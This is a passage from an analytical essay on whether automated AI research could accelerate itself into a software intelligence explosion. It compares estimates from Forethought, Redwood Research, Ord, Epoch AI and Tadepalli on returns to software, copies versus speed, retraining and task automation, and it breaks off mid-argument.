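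Much larger speedups are already being sold, but they need different chips. OpenAI's *Ultrafast mode preview* offers GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times the standard speed, or 750 tokens a second, on hardware from the chipmaker Cerebras. Access is limited to a small group of customers until OpenAI has more capacity. The preview shows that today's standard speeds are far from a physical limit, but speedups that need new hardware do not help a software intelligence explosion, which has to run on existing chips.

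### Does software keep making AI faster?

Fast mode offers a one-time trade of copies for speed, but the threshold depends on the effect of each further doubling of software. Suppose the trade is worthwhile and chips impose a fixed top speed. A developer would then run its AI researchers at that speed from the start. Later efficiency gains could only add copies, and the threshold for r would return to 1. The threshold stays below 1 only if better software keeps raising the top speed.

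The same goes for other advantages in speed. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, guesses in *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* that AI researchers will work at 50 times human speed when they first take over AI research. Only a factor of 5 comes from thinking faster. Working around the clock contributes a factor of 3, better coordination a factor of 2, and varying the amount of thought or switching to faster models another factor of 2. Together these make 60, which Redwood Research rounds down to 50. The gain from working around the clock can be made only once, so it raises the starting pace without affecting the threshold.

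Software can raise the top speed in several ways. A small model can draft several tokens for a large one to check in a single pass. Better training can also make a smaller model as good as a larger one, and smaller models are faster. How much faster depends on what limits their speed. If the limit is reading weights from memory, halving the number of weights can double the speed, and the whole gain goes to speed. If the limit is the number of layers, the gain in speed is smaller. In a model whose width and depth shrink together, halving the weights removes only about 21% of the layers, so each copy becomes 1.26 times as fast and the rest of the saving allows 1.59 times as many copies. With λ = 0.6, the threshold for r is 0.6 in the memory case and 0.82 in the layers case, provided research speeds up as much as the model does.

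Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 generates tokens up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 and costs 20% less per token. At the full 30%, a customer with the same hourly budget could run about 4% fewer copies, so nearly all the improvement in running costs would go to speed. A single release is weak evidence for a trend, though, and new hardware or a change in pricing could account for part of the improvement.

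Redwood Research expects speed to contribute much less over the longer run. It guesses that each tenfold increase in effective compute for training triples the number of copies but makes each only 1.25 times as fast. Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the training software. At that rate, speed doubles with every ten doublings of effective compute. A millionfold increase would bring about a thousand times as many copies, each thinking roughly four times as fast.

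Redwood Research's figures amount to a = 0.48 and b = 0.10 per doubling. If r counts doublings of training efficiency and λ is 0.6, these gains alone put the threshold at 1.57. Treating the extra speed as extra copies would raise it to 1.74, so the special value of speed makes only a modest difference. Both thresholds leave out smarter models, the third gain that Redwood Research expects from each tenfold increase.

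## What can a gain in training efficiency be spent on?

Most estimates of r count doublings of training efficiency, but more efficient training does not by itself put more researchers to work. The developer can use the gain to train an equally good model that takes less compute to run, train a better model, or finish training sooner. The threshold depends on how much extra research the developer gets from each doubling, so an r of 1.4 measured in training efficiency may or may not be enough.

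### Cheaper copies of equal ability

The simple loop most closely matches the case where the developer keeps ability the same and runs more copies. If each doubling of training efficiency brings *a* doublings of copies and nothing else, the threshold for *r* is 1/*a*.

The value of *a* depends on where the saving comes from. The computation needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its size (the number of weights) times the amount of data it learns from. The computation needed to run it depends mostly on size. In 2022, researchers at the AI company DeepMind found that a developer with more computation for training should increase size and data in the same proportion, a result now usually called Chinchilla scaling. Eth and Davidson apply it to a software improvement that makes a model half the size as good as the old one. The smaller model also needs half the data, so training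 takes a quarter of the computation and running takes half. Training efficiency has doubled twice while the number of copies that can be run has doubled once, so *a* is 0.5.

Other improvements, such as doing the calculations inside each layer with less compute, save the same proportion in training and running, so a is 1. Forethought concludes that a fourfold gain in training efficiency reduces the compute needed for running by a factor of two to four. This puts a between 0.5 and 1, and the threshold for r between 1 and 2. With λ = 0.6 and a measured r of 1.4, each doubling of training efficiency raises the pace of research by 13% if a is 1 and lowers it by 9% if a is 0.5. The pace stays the same if a is 0.71.

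Some gains fall outside this range. If better data lets a model of the same size learn as much from half as many examples, training takes half as much compute but running each copy takes the same amount, so a is 0. The developer can use part of the saving to reduce the compute each copy needs by training a smaller model for longer, with diminishing returns. Such gains may be common. In a review of the evidence on software progress, Epoch AI argues that much of the measured gain in language models probably comes from better data, including text that other models generate. In an earlier statistical breakdown, most of the estimated gain also came from more efficient use of data rather than of weights, but Epoch AI calls this weak evidence because the estimates are so uncertain.

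Other techniques reduce the computing resources needed to run a model, but not those needed to train it. Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Quantization stores the weights with fewer digits, and caching keeps the results of earlier calculations so the model doesn't have to repeat them.

There are few direct measurements of a. For image recognition, OpenAI found that runtime efficiency doubled about every 15 months and training efficiency about every 16 months, which makes a about 1.07. For language models, Eth and Davidson cite a doubling time of eight months for training efficiency and an informal estimate that the cost of running a model of constant performance halved every 3.6 months. Taken literally, these figures give an a of 2.2 and a threshold of 0.45. But running costs measured by price also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits, and the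 training figure excludes improvements made after a model's initial training. Eth and Davidson settle on six months for both, which makes a equal to 1, but this compromise between two flawed figures only weakly supports one-for-one conversion.

Forethought also estimates r from gains in runtime efficiency alone. It lowers the 1.4 estimate for computer vision to about 1, because training gains may convert into runtime gains at a rate as low as one half. It then raises the estimate to between 1 and 2 to account for distillation, quantization, caching and similar techniques. Since this estimate already includes the conversion, the threshold is again 1, and Forethought thinks r is fairly likely to exceed it.

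The first adjustment is reasonable, since full conversion would leave r at 1.4 and half conversion would reduce it to 0.7. The second is a judgment made without a calculation, and it may be too generous because some of these techniques run out. Quantization, for example, can halve the size of 16-bit weights only four times before they reach one bit, and the model may lose ability well before then. It can speed up research when it is introduced, but it can't supply another gain with every doubling of software.

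### A better model and fewer copies

Eth and Davidson observe that developers are generally much more excited by better models than by cheaper ones. They describe GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly a cheaper and faster GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 as an example of using efficiency gains to make a model more capable.

The larger model takes more compute to run. Suppose effective compute for training rises by a factor of Z. Model size and training data should grow in the same proportion, and their product has to grow by a factor of Z, so each grows by a factor of √Z. Each copy then needs √Z times as much compute to run, so the same hardware can run 1/√Z as many copies. The number of copies falls by 29% if effective compute doubles and by 90% if it rises a hundredfold.

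Developers have seen the opposite while buying more chips. With a hundred times as much hardware, a developer can train a model ten times as large and then run ten times as many copies as before. On fixed hardware, the model can still get larger, but the developer can't run more copies.

The √Z rule gives how much more computation it takes to run a larger model. However, the improvement that made training more efficient may also have reduced the computation needed to run models, and the developer keeps that saving. The table combines the two effects under Chinchilla scaling, with the physical computation for training held fixed.

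| Source of the gain in training efficiency | Doublings of copies if ability stays the same | Doublings of copies if the gain goes into ability |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs less data | 0 | −0.5 |
| The model needs fewer weights and less data, in equal proportion | 0.5 | 0 |
| Each calculation costs less, in training and running alike | 1 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, each weight contributes more to performance, so a model of the old size performs like a larger one but takes no more compute to run. Redwood Research's guess is 0.48 doublings of copies on top of the added ability. This is close to the bottom row, the most favorable of the three, unless the extra copies come from separate savings in the compute needed to run a model.

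Whatever the source of the gain, using it for a more able model instead of a cheaper one means giving up half a doubling of copies, which would have made the workforce 41% larger. The more able model is therefore the better choice if the extra ability from one doubling of effective compute helps research more than those extra copies would. With a measured r of 1.4, progress accelerates only if q, the value of that extra ability in doublings of copies, exceeds 1.21 in the top row, 0.71 in the middle row or 0.21 in the bottom row.

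These figures assume that each copy keeps its speed, but a larger model can also be slower. If the developer kept the same number of copies and let each one slow down by a factor of √Z, the loss would be greater, because at λ = 0.6 losing half a doubling of speed is equivalent to losing 0.83 doublings of copies.

### Shorter training runs

AI systems that do research also have to wait for their successors to finish training. Eth and Davidson imagine a developer whose training runs take two months and whose training efficiency has improved 30-fold. The developer could use a factor of 3 to shorten the next run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more powerful model. Measured in doublings, about a third of the gain goes to saving time.

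If each training run takes a constant fraction k of the time the previous run took, infinitely many runs fit into a finite period, equal to the length of the first run divided by 1 − k. If the first run takes two months, that period is 20 months at k = 0.9 and eight months at k = 0.75. Eth and Davidson point out that r must also stay above 1, and they concede that keeping it there might not leave enough of the efficiency gain to keep shortening the runs.

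A fixed split would raise the threshold. If a developer spent a third of every doubling on shorter runs, regardless of the pace of research, only two thirds would be left to increase research input, and r would have to exceed about 1.5.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) instead supposes that the developer shortens training only as much as acceleration requires. Each time the pace of software research doubles, training time has to halve, which uses one doubling of training efficiency. If software would otherwise double N times before the pace doubled, it now has to double N + 1 times. Forethought's rough median for N is five, so retraining raises the number of doublings needed to six.

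The same rule can go into the earlier formula for doubling times, in which each doubling takes 2^x times as long as the last, with x = p(1/r − 1) and p the exponent on parallel work. When progress accelerates, x is negative and equals −1/N. Replacing N with N + 1 changes x to

x / (1 + |x|)

Forethought also uses this expression when progress is slowing, because a developer can let training runs get longer again as research slows down. The denominator is always positive, so the new exponent has the same sign as x. Retraining therefore weakens acceleration but can't turn it into a slowdown, and the threshold doesn't move. At r = 1 the pace of research is constant, so none of the efficiency gain has to be spent on shortening training runs.

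| r | Exponent on parallel work | Length of each doubling relative to the last, without retraining | With retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 1 | any | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

With an r of 3, an exponent of 0.3 and a first doubling that takes a month, the equation reaches infinity after 7.7 months without retraining and 9.2 months with it, a delay of 19%. With an exponent of 1, the acceleration is much faster and the delay rises to 53%.

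Retraining hardly changes the results of Forethought's simulations. The chance of at least three years of AI progress in a single year is 57% with retraining and 56% without it. For at least ten years of progress, the figures are 19% and 17%. The increases may arise because the retraining rule also reduces the slowdown as software nears its limits.

The delay is much longer if training runs are still long when AI takes over the research. In a spreadsheet model, Forethought assumes that the first AI able to do all the research took 100 days to train, and that half of the computing power then goes to continuous retraining. For N = 3, software goes to infinity after 16 months instead of five, or after ten months if the initial training run took only 30 days. The formula gives a shorter delay because it assumes that developers have already been shortening their runs as research sped up.

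The formula also treats research and training as separate steps. This makes it somewhat pessimistic, because in practice researchers keep working while a model trains. Its assumption that halving the computation halves the training time is more optimistic. Forethought warns that retraining could slow progress much more if developers can't divide the work of training among enough chips. Extra chips can shorten training only so far, because training adjusts the weights in a long series of steps, each starting from the result of the last.

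### If the loop has a minimum length

The law of motion assumes that better software adds to research input as soon as someone discovers it. Ord instead counts complete trips around the feedback loop, from one AI system to its improved successor, and calls the time each trip takes the generation time. He proves that software reaches a vertical asymptote if and only if it grows without bound as the number of trips increases and the generation times add up to a finite total.

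Neither condition is enough by itself. Software can't become infinite after a finite number of trips if each brings a finite improvement, or even after infinitely many trips if it approaches a ceiling.

Generation times have to shrink towards zero fast enough for their sum to converge. If the first generation takes a month and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all finish within two months. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n of a month, the times still shrink towards zero, but the first thousand generations take 7.5 months, the first million take 14.4 months, and the total grows without limit.

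If the sum of the generation times doesn't converge, there is no asymptote, however much each trip improves the software. In one of Ord's examples, each trip multiplies the software level A by 2^A, yet there is no asymptote because the generation times are 1/n. With slightly shorter generation times of 1/n^1.01, there is an asymptote even if the nth trip adds only 1/n to the software level.

If trips have a minimum length, only finitely many can finish before any given date, so software cannot reach infinity in a finite time. Growth can still outpace any exponential. Suppose software starts at 1 and each month grows by the square of its current level. It reaches 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in the first four months, then passes three million in the fifth. In the continuous version of the same rule, software reaches infinity after one month, when the monthly version has only reached 2.

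An r above 1 can therefore still mean acceleration when trips have a minimum length, as long as the proportional improvement per trip keeps rising as more AI researchers join the work. If each trip improves software by the same proportion, growth accelerates only while trips are getting shorter, and stops accelerating once they reach the minimum length. Progress then continues at a constant and possibly very high exponential rate. Ord finds this quite plausible, and expects a plateau to follow as software approaches its limits.

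A minimum length for training runs would have a similar effect. With a first run of 60 days and k = 0.9, infinitely many runs would finish by day 600. If no run could take less than a week, the developer would reach that limit after 21 runs, around day 534, and only nine more would finish by day 600.

Developers can also improve an AI system without training a new model, for example by changing its scaffolding, the software around the model that lets it use tools and divide up work. Each round of improvement could take seconds, but Ord thinks these improvements would soon run out if the model stayed the same.

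Ord also warns against confusing generation time with doubling time. If every trip takes a month and successive trips bring two, four and eight doublings, the doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at a month. Falling doubling times are a sign of acceleration, but they don't show that software is heading for an asymptote.

### Gains that depend on scale

Estimates of r so far come from a period when developers were also using more and more computation to train their models. Some software improvements save more at larger scales, so part of the measured progress may have come from the growth in computation rather than from new ideas. That part of the progress would stop if the amount of hardware stayed fixed.

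*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides the most direct evidence. It compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. Epoch AI reports that the transformer's efficiency advantage was 6.3-fold at 10^15 arithmetic operations of training and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, so the advantage grew about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in operations. If the trend continues to 10^23 operations, the total gain is over 20,000-fold, and most of it comes from the move from LSTMs to transformers and the switch to the Chinchilla balance between model size and data.

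A rough calculation shows how much this could affect r. According to Eth and Davidson, the computation used to train the most powerful models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, a developer that kept using the same transformer would see its advantage over an LSTM grow about 1.8-fold a year without finding anything new. If measured software progress is threefold a year, slightly more than half of its doublings would come from scale. An r estimated at 1.4 from that progress would then fall to about 0.66 on fixed hardware.

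The result depends heavily on the comparison with LSTMs. Compared with an early transformer, most later changes in the breakdown had small effects that did not grow with scale, with Chinchilla the main exception. The experiments also stopped at 10^18 operations, so the figure of 20,000 extrapolates the trend by five orders of magnitude. Still, fixed hardware could make improvements harder to discover as well as to use. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* points out that the improvements that help most at large scale may look modest in small experiments, so researchers could miss them.

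Forethought corrects for fixed scale in its main estimate of r. OpenAI measured efficiency in image recognition at a fixed level of performance and found that it doubled every 16 months, compared with every nine months in Epoch AI's estimate. Forethought therefore multiplies r by 9/16, which lowers it from 3 to 1.7. The two studies cover different years and use different methods, so scale may not explain the whole gap.

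Forethought doesn't apply this correction to its estimate based only on reducing the compute needed to run each copy. Applying it would lower the range from 1–2 to 0.56–1.1. Most of the new range is below the threshold, so it's doubtful that this reduction alone could keep research accelerating.

Other evidence points to a smaller role for scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) tested whether the benefits of larger models and more data had changed over time, and found that any change was negligible. A version of its statistical model in which this was the only form of progress fit the data about as well as one with no progress. But newer models also tend to be larger, which makes it hard to separate new ideas from scale in this kind of data. Controlled experiments avoid that problem, but so far they have only been done at small scales.

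Growing scale also doesn't easily explain progress at low levels of ability. Cunningham and colleagues credit better algorithms with cutting the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Training efficiency therefore doubled about every nine months, even as the target needed less and less computation. Small training runs can benefit greatly from new software, but researchers may still have needed large experiments to find those improvements.

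Estimates of r may also be too low because they use a low figure for software progress. Earlier estimates of r for language models assumed threefold progress a year, but Epoch AI now estimates roughly tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. For the same growth in research effort, using tenfold instead of threefold would roughly double r. After weighing this against the role of scale, Epoch AI still considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than it did before the review, but doesn't rule one out.

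Better data could keep progress going on fixed hardware. Epoch AI says that capabilities improved over a recent year in which training computation grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. But if better data only reduces the amount of data a model needs, it doesn't reduce the computation needed to run each copy, and using the gain to make the model more capable means running fewer copies. Research would then accelerate only if the AI researchers' greater ability made up for their smaller number.

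## How many copies is a smarter model worth?

Forethought counts an improvement as one doubling of software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would. This includes improvements that only make each copy smarter, without adding more copies.

Gains in ability need a rule like this because they have no natural unit of measurement. In their earlier Forethought paper, Eth and Davidson point out that the progress from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT would be hard to measure. OpenAI made ChatGPT by training GPT-3.5 to hold a helpful conversation and adding a good interface. Eth and Davidson think such gains may have mattered more than efficiency gains, since AI has become economically important mainly by doing new things.

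Suppose a smarter model makes research m times as fast with the same number of copies. Doubling the copies would multiply the pace by 2^λ, so the smarter model is worth

q = log₂(m) / λ

doublings of copies. At λ = 0.6, a model that makes research twice as fast is worth 1.67 doublings, the same as a doubling of speed.

### Where the exchange rate comes from

To use the rule, Forethought must estimate how many doublings of copies one doubling of training efficiency is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggest about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought gives the experiments more weight and chooses 2. The paper describes this evidence only in general terms and links to working notes for the estimates, so the figures are hard to assess.

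According to a footnote, Forethought calculates these figures by adding 0.5 to N, the number of times research output per unit of running computation doubles when effective compute for training doubles. N must therefore be 1.2 in the experiments and 2.0 in the productivity studies. In an online comment, Davidson gives a similar range of one to two.

N already accounts for the extra computation needed to run a larger model, because it measures output per unit of computation. Suppose doubling effective compute produces a model whose copies each do 3.2 times as much research, a gain of 1.7 doublings. The larger model takes √2 times as much computation to run, which reduces the number of copies by half a doubling, so N is 1.2. Forethought then adds the half doubling back, returning the total to 1.7, because the improvement that made training more efficient also reduces the computation needed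 to run the new model by a factor of √2. Subtracting the larger model's extra computation from this total would count it twice.

The added 0.5 is right if an improvement reduces the weights and the data a model needs by the same proportion. Other improvements save more or less computation when the model runs, which changes the exchange rate.

| Source of the gain in training efficiency | Doublings of copies, from experiments | Threshold for r | Doublings of copies, from productivity studies | Threshold for r |
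|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs less data | 1.2 | 0.83 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| The model needs fewer weights and less data | 1.7 | 0.59 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Each calculation costs less | 2.2 | 0.45 | 3.0 | 0.33 |

By these estimates, greater ability more than makes up for having fewer copies, even when better data is the only improvement. But the estimates imply very large gains. At an exchange rate of 2, a tenfold increase in effective compute is worth a hundred times as many copies, and a thousandfold increase is worth a million times as many.

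### A check against surveys

In the online discussion of the paper, Davidson later checked the exchange rate against other evidence. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, had surveyed researchers at AI companies. Their answers implied that a company staffed entirely by top researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one staffed entirely by median researchers. Redwood Research's guesses about scaling imply that raising an AI from the level of a median researcher to that of a top one takes about 180 times as much effective compute.

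Combining the two, Davidson found that each tenfold increase in effective compute makes research about 2.2 times as fast, while Forethought's assumptions imply four times as fast. A millionfold increase would speed up research about 110-fold at the lower rate and about 4,100-fold at the higher one. Davidson called the discrepancy fairly big and said the paper may have given quality too much weight.

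Davidson also recognized that the lower figure is incomplete. Redwood Research expects each tenfold increase in effective compute to bring more copies and some extra speed, as well as higher quality. With Forethought's exponent of 0.3 on parallel work, the gain in quality is worth 1.14 doublings of copies per doubling of effective compute. The extra copies add 0.48, and the extra speed adds another 0.10 even if a gain in speed is worth no more than an equal gain in copies. The total is about 1.7, the same as the estimate from machine-learning experiments.

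With that total, the threshold for r is 0.58, whereas Redwood Research's figures for copies and speed alone put it at 1.74. Most measured values of r fall between the two, so they exceed the threshold only if quality is included. The agreement on a total of 1.7 is mildly reassuring, but it could be a coincidence, because this total combines survey answers with one forecaster's guesses.

### Raising r or lowering the threshold

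Forethought applies the exchange rate by raising r and keeping the threshold at 1. It starts from 1.4 doublings of training efficiency for each doubling of research input. If each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of copies, each doubling of research input yields 2.8 doublings of software.

Leaving r at 1.4 and lowering the threshold to 0.5 is equally valid, since 2r exceeds 1 exactly when r exceeds 0.5. Both methods predict the same pace of research. With λ = 0.6 and r = 1.4, β is 0.43, and a doubling of training efficiency multiplies the pace by 2^(1.2 − 0.43), or 1.71. In Forethought's units, r is 2.8 and β is 0.21, so each doubling of software multiplies the pace by 1.31. A doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of software, so it multiplies the pace by 1.31 squared, which is also 1.71.

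Using both methods would count the exchange rate twice. In a field with a measured r of 0.4, for example, the converted value is 0.8 and progress fizzles. Comparing 0.8 with the lowered threshold of 0.5 would wrongly predict acceleration.

The exchange rate also affects the starting pace. If training efficiency doubles every six months, as Forethought assumes, and each doubling is worth two doublings of copies, software doubles every three months. With an exchange rate of 1.7, it would double about every three and a half months.

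### Forethought's estimate, step by step

Four more adjustments lower r from 2.8 to 1.2, Forethought's median estimate. The table lists each factor and the resulting value of r.

| Adjustment | r afterwards | Factor | Does it concern conversion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from computer vision | 1.4 | | No |
| More efficient training gives better models | 2.8 | 2 | Yes |
| Developers also improve models after initial training | 4 | 1.45 | Partly |
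| Computation for experiments stops growing | 3 | 0.75 | No |
| Hardware stays at a fixed scale | 1.7 | 0.56 | No |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over the research | 1.2 | 0.7 | No |

Only the step to 2.8 is purely a conversion. The step to 4 also converts faster thinking and greater ability into copies, but it adds a further source of progress. Davidson estimates the adjustment as an increase of one to two times. The factor of 1.45 is near the middle of that range and was not calculated separately.

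The steps to 3 and 1.7 correct for conditions that helped past research but would be absent if hardware were fixed. The last step accounts for progress before full automation. Forethought assumes that software is about ten tenfold improvements from its limits, and that r falls by the same amount with each one until it reaches zero. Starting from 1.7, r falls by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement, so three by 2030 would lower it by about 0.5.

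That final subtraction could put r on either side of the threshold. In an earlier version of the calculation, Davidson counted six tenfold improvements by 2030, which would have reduced r to about 0.7. Davidson then judged that r would fall by less, perhaps by 0.5, once improvements after initial training were included. Both versions cite a rate of about one tenfold improvement every two years, which fits the published count of three better than the earlier count of six.

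Since r falls by a tenth of its starting value with each tenfold improvement, the last step multiplies r by 0.7. Every step is then a multiplication, so the final r is about 0.6 times the exchange rate. The break-even exchange rate is therefore about 1.67, just below the 1.7 from machine-learning experiments. The estimate from human productivity would give a final r of 1.5. If better data were the only source of progress, the lower estimate of 1.2 doublings would give a final r of 0.72.

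Forethought's estimate of r ranges from 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts about 58% of the probability above the threshold of 1. Scaling the whole range in proportion to the exchange rate would put 51% above the threshold at a rate of 1.7 and 68% at a rate of 2.5. These percentages assume the rest of the estimate stays the same, so they show only how much the result depends on the exchange rate.

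### Why a harsher penalty favors quality

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told Davidson that gains in ability matter especially when the penalty on parallel work is large. This is because, as with faster thinking, it takes more copies to match a given gain when each extra copy adds less.

Applied to the two estimates from the survey check, the formula gives the following values per doubling of effective compute.

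| Exponent on parallel work | If research becomes 4 times as fast per tenfold increase | If it becomes 2.2 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.0 doublings of copies | 0.57 doublings |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.86 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 1.14 |

A harsher penalty (a lower λ) can also turn a slowdown into acceleration if r is fixed by measurement, because a lower λ then implies a lower β. Suppose r is measured at 1, and each doubling of training efficiency makes the AI researchers good enough to work 1.3 times as fast, with no change in their number. If λ is 0.6, β must also be 0.6, so harder ideas divide the pace by 1.52 and research slows by 14%. If λ is 0.3, β is also 0.3, so harder ideas divide the pace by only 1.23 and research speeds up by 6%.

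Davidson has made a similar argument about speed. With a lower λ, growing human teams can explain less of past progress, but the gains from automated research shrink less, because some of them come from faster thinking. In the same comment, he says he would now use a median λ of about 0.4 and thinks there may be some evidence for values as low as 0.2. He concludes that a low λ makes self-accelerating research slightly more likely.

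The argument assumes that the penalty does not also reduce the value of quality. It might, if very capable copies of one model all recognize the same promising idea and pursue it at once. The effect of λ also depends on the type of evidence. A survey of how much faster a company would progress measures m directly, so the value in copies depends on λ. An experiment that measures how much running computation a better-trained model saves gives a result already close to a number of copies, which should not rise when λ falls.

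Forethought's simulations vary λ, the exponent on parallel work, but keep the exchange rate between model quality and number of copies fixed. That makes sense only if the evidence behind the rate already measures quality in copies. If its productivity studies compare the output of individual people, the conversion may understate the value of quality. Doubling every researcher's output, with no additional duplication of work, would double the pace of research. At λ = 0.6, getting the same speedup from more copies would take 1.67 doublings of their number, but Forethought would count the quality improvement as worth only one.

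### Research taste

Some of this extra ability is research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and learning from the results. Suppose one in ten of a team's experiments produces something useful. If better judgment raises that to one in five, the team makes twice as many discoveries with the same chips. Doubling the number of copies without improving their judgment would produce more ideas for experiments, but the same chips could run only a smaller share of those experiments.

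*AI 2027* suggests how much research taste might matter. According to Forethought, it forecasts a fivefold speedup from a superhuman coder, which matches the best people at programming but has weaker research taste. It forecasts a 417-fold speedup from a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best people at the whole job. Both run in large numbers at high speed, so most of the 83-fold difference comes from ability.

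Matching that difference would take about 1,600 times as many copies at λ = 0.6, and about 2.5 million times as many at λ = 0.3. These figures are forecasts rather than measurements, but they show that the number of copies a large gain in ability is worth depends heavily on the penalty on parallel work.

The AI Futures Model, a later forecasting model from the same group, makes taste a separate input. Coding labor and computation determine how many experiments a company runs, and taste multiplies the progress it makes from each one. The penalty on parallel work applies to labor but not to taste, so doubling taste doubles research effort. In the simpler equation used here, doubling taste is therefore worth 1/λ doublings of the number of copies.

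Taste could therefore keep research accelerating even if the number of copies, their speed and the number of experiments all stayed fixed. This would happen if each doubling of software brought more than β doublings of taste. At λ = 0.6 and a measured r of 1.4, β is 0.43, so taste would have to improve by at least 35% with every doubling of training efficiency.

It is unclear whether taste can keep improving at that rate. If one experiment in ten is useful, perfect selection can raise the success rate only tenfold, which is 3.3 doublings. Further gains would have to come from finding experiments with more valuable results.

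### Intelligence without a unit

Ord explains that modelers who measure AI by its efficiency avoid the very difficult problem of measuring intelligence. It is clear what it means to run twice as many equally able AI researchers on the same chips, but not what it means for a model to be twice as intelligent.

Forethought's rule avoids part of this problem because it only compares two ways of speeding up research, which doesn't require a scale of intelligence. That is the right comparison for deciding whether AI research accelerates itself, although the same model might be worth a different number of copies in medicine or law.

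The difficulty returns if the exchange rate changes as AI improves. Suppose training efficiency doubles every month, but the value of each doubling falls from two doublings of copies to one. Progress measured in copies then slows by half, even though training efficiency is still doubling every month. Forethought uses one exchange rate throughout, although its evidence for that rate comes from small experiments and from differences among people.

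A constant exchange rate also keeps the growth equation simple, with each doubling of software multiplying the growth rate by the same factor. Ord shows that if the growth rate of A instead rises in proportion to log A, each doubling adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. Growth is then still faster than any exponential, but it doesn't reach infinity in finite time. Diminishing returns to intelligence could produce a pattern like this, which a single threshold for r would not distinguish from more explosive growth.

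### When no number of copies would be enough

A reader of the Forethought paper objected online that a superintelligent researcher might do things in a month that no number of people could do in that time. Someone who had memorized and understood the whole internet would notice connections that no group of ordinary specialists could. Each new AI might also find many ideas that are easy for it but were almost impossible for everyone before it. If so, past data on how quickly ideas get harder to find would be a poor guide.

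Davidson agreed that most progress would probably come from greater intelligence, since developers would already have plenty of copies. But he replied that small differences in ability are enough to estimate how many copies a smarter model is worth. Suppose researchers one standard deviation better than average are each worth three average ones, and tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. If each further standard deviation brings the same 1.5-fold gain, researchers nearly six standard deviations above average would make progress ten times as fast as average ones.

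In this example, that researcher counts as about 500 average ones. Davidson accepts that 500 average researchers might never achieve the same thing. The model assumes that copies can substitute for intelligence and that additional copies remain useful without limit. Both assumptions are unrealistic, and he hopes they roughly cancel out.

Converting a gain in pace into copies means dividing by λ, and the growth equation multiplies by the same λ to turn the copies back into pace. The two steps cancel, so the arithmetic works even if the 500 researchers never exist. But an analyst who lowers λ for very large teams should apply the lower value only to actual copies. Applying it to copy-equivalents as well would understate the benefit of intelligence, because it would count crowding among researchers who don't exist.

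Forethought's exchange rate depends mainly on the assumption that each step in ability brings the same proportional gain in research. If new AI systems keep finding ideas that were out of reach for everyone before them, the gains could grow with each step, and the exchange rate would be too low. Davidson suggested testing this by comparing the best researcher with the tenth best, and guessed that the result would raise the estimate. That comparison would still only provide evidence about people, and the exchange rate has to hold for AI systems far more capable than people.

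Adding up the gains also assumes that extra copies and greater ability can always replace each other. That assumption doesn't hold in a model by Tadepalli, which separates the number of copies from the share of research tasks AI can do.

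## Can more copies make up for missing capabilities?

If AI cannot do some part of research, running more copies will not get that part done. Copy-equivalence hides this problem. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, illustrates it with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If research effort were a single total, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead treats research as a range of separate tasks.

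### Copies and tasks

In Tadepalli's model, people can do every research task, but AI can do only a fraction of them, called the automated task share. The numbers of people and chips stay fixed, so better software can help in only two ways. It can raise efficiency, which is how much a unit of computation accomplishes on the automated tasks, or capability, which is the automated task share.

This puts the line between efficiency and capability in an unusual place. If a model that already writes code starts writing better code at the same cost, that counts as efficiency. An improvement counts as capability only if it lets AI do a task it could not do before. Much of what Forethought would call higher quality therefore falls under efficiency, and within each task, enough adequate work can substitute for excellent work. Tadepalli finds this substitution easier to accept for a single task than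 for research as a whole.

The tasks are complements, so plentiful work on one only partly makes up for a shortage on another. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ_t, measures how far it does. At σ_t = 0, research needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and the model allows any value below 1. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses similar ingredients for research fields in general: the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them and the strength of bottlenecks. (The law of motion comes from a different economist, Charles Jones.)

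The arithmetic is simplest at σ_t = 0.5. While people work only on the tasks AI cannot do, research output R follows

1/R = (automated share)²/X + (human-only share)²/L

where L is the number of people and X is the amount of AI labor, counted in researcher-equivalents. Suppose a company has 1,000 people, who would produce an output of 1,000 without AI.

| Automated task share | Output with 100,000 AI researchers | Output with 1,000,000 AI researchers |
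|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55,000 | 93,000 |
| 99% | 101,000 | 926,000 |

If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks, having ten times as many AI researchers raises output by only 67%, and no number of AI researchers could raise it above 100,000. Keeping the original 100,000 AI researchers but automating 99% of the tasks raises output by 83%, to 101,000, which equals the company's total labor. Making both changes raises output almost 17-fold. If their effects multiplied, as they do under copy-equivalence, output would rise only about threefold.

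### The two conditions

Suppose each doubling of software multiplies efficiency by 2^η and the human-only share by 2^(−μ). If η = 1 and μ = 0.3, each doubling lets the same chips supply twice as much AI labor and reduces the human-only share by 19%.

Research output can never exceed the total supply of labor, L + X, which eventually grows as A^η. It also cannot exceed what the people would allow if AI labor were unlimited:

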